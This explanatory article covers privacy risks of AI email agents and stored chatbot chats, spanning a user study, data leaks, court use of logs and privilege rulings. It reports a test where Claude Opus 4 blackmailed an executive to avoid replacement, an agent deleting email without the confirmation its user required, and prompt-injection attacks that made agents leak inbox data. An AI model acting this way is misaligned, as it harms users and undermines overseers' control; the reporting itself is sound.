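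A language model wrote the nine versions by combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. The mildest said only that "a friend of mine" was settling into a healthier routine. The most revealing included her name, her morning jog in the park and the place where she had attended a support meeting.

The 169 participants, all in the United States, each imagined being the sender, the recipient or the person whose information was shared. About half imagined the sender's AI agent sharing the information, and the rest imagined the sender sharing it. They accepted or rejected each version, producing 1,650 sets of nine answers. Participants rejected every version in 13% of the sets, accepted every version in 15%, and accepted only some in the other 72%.

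People were much less accepting when the information was about someone other than the sender. When a message fully identified another person, the estimated acceptance rate was 25.4% among people with a relatively low need for privacy and 15.1% among those with a relatively high one. When senders revealed their own information, the rates were 67.5% and 52.6%. The two sets of scenarios also differed in other ways, so whose information it was may not explain the whole gap.

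#### The effect of using an agent

Using an agent made people less tolerant of identifying details, whether the information was the sender's own or someone else's, though it didn't significantly lower acceptance overall. When people imagined revealing their own information, identifying themselves lowered acceptance if they used an agent but made no detectable difference if they didn't.

Guo and colleagues then looked at each version separately. The table shows the changes that were statistically significant.

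| Whose information | Who judged the message | Kind of message | Change in acceptance with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sender's | Sender | Fully identifiable, with little or moderate detail | Down 24 points |
| The sender's | Recipient | Fully identifiable | Down 28 to 30 points |
| Someone else's | Recipient | Fully identifiable | Down 13 to 15 points |
| Someone else's | Recipient | Detailed but not identifiable | Up 14 to 16 points |

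People who imagined someone else sharing their secret showed no significant change for any version. Perhaps they objected so strongly to being named that the agent made little difference. The rise in the last row is harder to explain, though recipients may feel less like gossips when software tells them an anonymous story.

The question's wording may explain some of the agent's effect. Participants in the agent group judged messages that an assistant "automatically shared", while the other group's question didn't include the word "automatically". They may have objected less to the AI than to sending messages without review, which the students in Pochampally and colleagues' study also objected to. The study also highlighted the names and details in each message, so people may notice them less in ordinary use.

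#### One study, published twice

The dataset in *CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) almost certainly comes from the same experiment as the first study, so it doesn't independently confirm the findings about people. It has the same numbers of participants, scenarios and answers, and the researchers recruited people through the same website in the same month, August 2025.

The new part tests whether AI models can predict someone's limits. Twelve models saw a person's answers to up to six scenarios and predicted that person's answer to another. The best, GPT-5.4, was right 72.5% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right about half the time. An agent that relied on these predictions would misjudge more than a quarter of messages.

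This is partly because people are hard to predict. Two people judging the same scenario from the same position agreed on only 59% of the versions, and one person's answers to two scenarios matched 64% of the time. An agent that can predict what its user will say about her divorce may still fail to predict what she will say about her debts, so it should show her the message before sending it.

Review would also catch other mistakes. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, said that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email even though she had told it to confirm before acting. Sending a message by mistake is harder to undo than deleting one, because a backup can restore deleted mail but nothing can make a recipient forget what they read.

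### Conversations that leak from AI companies

Many chats have leaked without a hack. In July 2025, journalists found thousands of ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. Users had created links to share them and ticked a box that let search engines list them, though many probably hadn't understood what the box did. OpenAI removed the option. The next month, *Forbes* reported that Google had listed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok after users pressed its "share" button.

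In October 2026 the security news site Cybernews found an unprotected store of 17.6 million files belonging to 302.ai, a service that gives access to many AI models. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), these included more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. Nobody has confirmed that criminals opened them, but the people in the logs may never find out.

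Some services also send conversations to other companies by design. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) examined what the websites of 42 chatbots, including some for health, law and education, sent to companies that track visitors for advertising or analytics. Half of the sites (21) sent conversation titles, and nine sent the user's exact words. Many also sent the user's email address, which lets a tracking company connect the conversation to a person.

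A leaked title can be enough to give away a secret, as with "Telling my husband I'm leaving". The study shows that choosing a well-known kind of service, such as a legal chatbot, doesn't guarantee confidentiality. The 42 sites vary greatly in size, so the study doesn't show that half of all users are affected.

#### Blackmail

Intimate messages are useful to a blackmailer because their owner will pay to keep them from particular people. In 2015 hackers published the data of more than 30 million accounts on Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs. Criminals then emailed users to demand bitcoin and threatened to tell the spouses of those who didn't pay. Paying could not make the data private again because it was already public.

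Comparable cases based on leaked AI chats are hard to find. Such chats can contain material for blackmail, since many of the people Rainie and Husser surveyed confided secrets to AI. But blackmailing thousands of people one at a time takes work, and a rambling conversation may not show who the user is or who would care about their secrets.

An agent itself could in principle misuse what it reads. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave AI models control of email at a fictional company. The messages revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, an older model, threatened to expose the affair in 96% of trials. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, and said they knew of no such case in real use.

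### Mail from strangers

An agent that reads email is especially exposed to prompt injection because anyone who knows the address can send it text. If the agent can also send data out, it may leak private mail the attacker wants.

In 2025 the security company Radware showed that a single email could make ChatGPT's research agent leak personal data from a connected Gmail account, without the user clicking anything. Radware told OpenAI in June, and OpenAI fixed the flaw before the details became public in September. Neither company knew of anyone who had used it in a real attack.

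Fixing one flaw hasn't removed the underlying weakness. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reports that researchers got Microsoft's Copilot to leak a password from a user's inbox, and that others got Grok to reveal users' chats. The Grok attack still worked in August, two months after xAI learned of it. So far the public evidence comes mostly from researchers' demonstrations, which show that the attacks are possible but not that they are common.

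### Chats as evidence

Some of the clearest harm from stored conversations has come from their use in court. Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) report in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* that the *Washington Post* found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years. In one, a teenager sued social media companies over his mental health, and the companies' lawyers put his private conversations with ChatGPT, including a question about his father, into the court record.

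In a Missouri case, a student asked ChatGPT whether anyone could find out that he had damaged cars in a car park. He let the police search his phone, and they found the conversation. He pleaded guilty and got five years of probation. In this case and many others, the logs came from the user's own device, so protecting the AI company's servers would have made no difference.

AI companies also give users' data to the authorities. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier, but a tiny share of its hundreds of millions of users. It also reports some users without a request, if a reviewer sees an imminent and credible threat to others. One report led to the conviction of a Florida man who had described plans to kill his former girlfriend. Few people would have put his privacy first, but such reports depend on software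 scanning everyone's chats and staff reading some of them.

Courts can order an AI company to keep or hand over the chats of people who have no part in a lawsuit. In a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and others, a court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep conversations, including ones that users had deleted. That order ended in September, but in January 2026 a judge upheld another that required OpenAI to hand over 20 million randomly chosen conversations with identifying details removed. National Law Review's *Your AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026) links the dispute to a wider trend of courts allowing access to chats.

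#### Whether chats are privileged

In the United States, two protections can keep legal discussions out of evidence. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communication with a lawyer to get legal advice, and work-product protection covers material prepared for a lawsuit. Neither ordinarily covers a chat about symptoms or a marriage.

The first major ruling involved Bradley Heppner, a financial executive under investigation for fraud. After he received a subpoena, he used the consumer version of Claude to work out his defence and sent the resulting documents to his lawyer. The FBI seized about 31 of them when it searched his home (HSF Kramer, *New York Court Finds That Client Chats With Claude Are Not Privileged*, 2026). In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that neither protection applied.

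NAAG's *AI Emerging Tech Brief* (2026) lists the judge's reasons for rejecting attorney-client privilege: Claude isn't a lawyer, Anthropic's terms allowed it to train on conversations and disclose them, and Heppner's lawyer hadn't asked him to use Claude. The second reason could be too broad. Critics point out that email and cloud storage companies also reserve the right to disclose what they hold, yet lawyers use these services every day.

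On the day Rakoff announced his decision, a federal court in Michigan protected the ChatGPT logs of Sohyon Warner, who was suing over discrimination at work. She had no lawyer and had used the chatbot to prepare her case. The court treated the logs as work product and held that she hadn't given up that protection by sharing her thoughts with ChatGPT, because ChatGPT is a tool, not a person.

The rulings partly reflect these different circumstances. DLA Piper (2026) reads the Heppner decision narrowly, as one about a non-lawyer who used a public tool that promised no privacy. Later courts have leaned towards protection:

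- In June the Texas Business Court held that a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations can be work product, joining two federal courts, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). But the company in that case still had to reveal which of the other side's documents it had given the chatbot, as National Law Review's *Everything’s Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (2026) notes.
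- The same month, a New York state judge blocked a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records because they were legal research for a lawsuit (The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026)).

Similar questions have reached courts in Britain and South Africa, writes Jacklin-Levin (2026), in *Watch out for AI’s potential impact on legal privilege*.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that conversations with AI deserve the kind of protection people have with a doctor or lawyer. Those protections exist because people who fear exposure may not ask for help, and that reason applies to some chats. But a doctor owes her patients duties that a chatbot company doesn't owe its users, and OpenAI would benefit from a rule that kept its users' conversations out of lawsuits against it. A narrower law could protect the user's right to confidentiality without letting the company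 use that right to withhold evidence.

### Secrecy of communications in law

In the EU, confidentiality of communications is a fundamental right. With some exceptions, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002 bans anyone other than the users from intercepting or storing messages or their metadata without the users' consent. Since December 2020 it has covered webmail and messaging apps as well as phone companies.

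The Directive was written for messages in transit between people. It fits poorly when a recipient lets an agent read mail that has already arrived, and it probably doesn't cover a conversation between a person and a chatbot, which has only one human participant. The GDPR still applies in both cases. The Commission proposed a new law on communications in 2017 but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

American law depends more on who consents. The federal Wiretap Act bans intercepting a message in transit unless one participant consents. California and some other states require everyone's consent for confidential conversations. The Stored Communications Act limits when an email provider may disclose the messages it holds, but allows disclosure if either the sender or a recipient consents. Police generally need a warrant for the contents of emails. Courts haven't settled how far the Stored Communications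 Act covers conversations with a chatbot.

A woman who connects her mailbox to an AI service has usually given all the consent that federal law requires, including for messages her sister wrote. California classifies message content as sensitive, which gives the sister a right to limit its use, but she can't use that right if she doesn't know that an AI company has her emails.

### The people who never agreed

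European law gives the sister more rights on paper. The GDPR doesn't apply to a person's purely private use of data, so the woman is unlikely to break it by connecting her mailbox, but the AI company must still comply. If the sister's emails mention her depression, they contain health data, and the woman can't give explicit consent on her sister's behalf. The company would need another exception in Article 9, and it isn't obvious which one fits.

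Companies must also notify people whose data they obtain from someone else, unless this would take disproportionate effort. A company that reads millions of mailboxes will probably rely on that exception. The people who wrote the emails would still have the right to object or to have their data deleted, but they would get no notice prompting them to do so.

Such people may gain little from suing, as an earlier dispute over Gmail shows. Google used to scan emails to target advertising, including emails from people who had no Gmail account and had never accepted its terms. Some of them sued. In a settlement that a court approved in 2018, Google agreed to change how it scanned messages, but the people whose emails it had scanned received no money.

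Their absence also distorts the privacy calculus. Suppose an agent would save the woman $100 worth of time a year, and the risk to her own data is worth $30. She gains by connecting her mailbox. But if 200 people have written to her and each bears a risk worth 50 cents, the total is:

*$100 − $30 − (200 × $0.50) = −$30*

In a 2022 economic model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, people share too much when their data reveal things about others, because some of the harm falls on those other people.

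People can't reasonably be expected to get permission from everyone who writes to them. They have always shown letters to a spouse or an assistant, and much of the mail in an inbox comes from shops. A better guide is contextual integrity, which means respecting the terms on which the writer sent the message. A plumber who emails a quote has no reason to mind if an agent compares it with another, but a friend who writes about her miscarriage expects only the recipient to read it. Guo and colleagues argue that users shouldn't be the only ones to decide what their agents may reveal about other people, especially when the stakes are high. Their participants seemed to partly agree, since they rejected most messages that identified another person.

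### How much to keep from the AI

People have good reason to refuse an AI standing access to their main mailbox. That access can be used to get into their other accounts, it exposes what others have told them in confidence, and it lets strangers send the agent malicious instructions by email (prompt injection). The case for refusing is strongest when the AI comes from a new or little-known company, because one more company would then have access to the mailbox. It is weaker when the AI comes from the company that already stores the mail, because refusing wouldn't remove the data from its servers, though prompt injection would still be a risk.

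Someone who would gain a lot from an email agent can reduce the risk by giving it a separate address for bookings and receipts and keeping password resets and personal messages in another account.

People have little reason to refuse to share a single dull message with an AI. If the message contains someone else's secret, they can remove the name and any telling details, though a rare illness or an unusual job may still reveal whose secret it is. An agent that only drafts emails is much safer than one that sends them, as long as the user reads the drafts.

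Most people seem less careful than they should be about their conversations with the AI itself. The chance that a stranger will read any one of them is probably small, but it rises sharply for someone in a lawsuit, a custody dispute or a criminal investigation, who should ask a lawyer before discussing the case with a chatbot. Everyone else should leave out names and delete old conversations, including copies on the phone, though nobody should delete anything that may be evidence in a case. A judge ordered the tyre salesman in a Michigan lawsuit to pay some of his former employer's legal fees after the employer found that he had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted.
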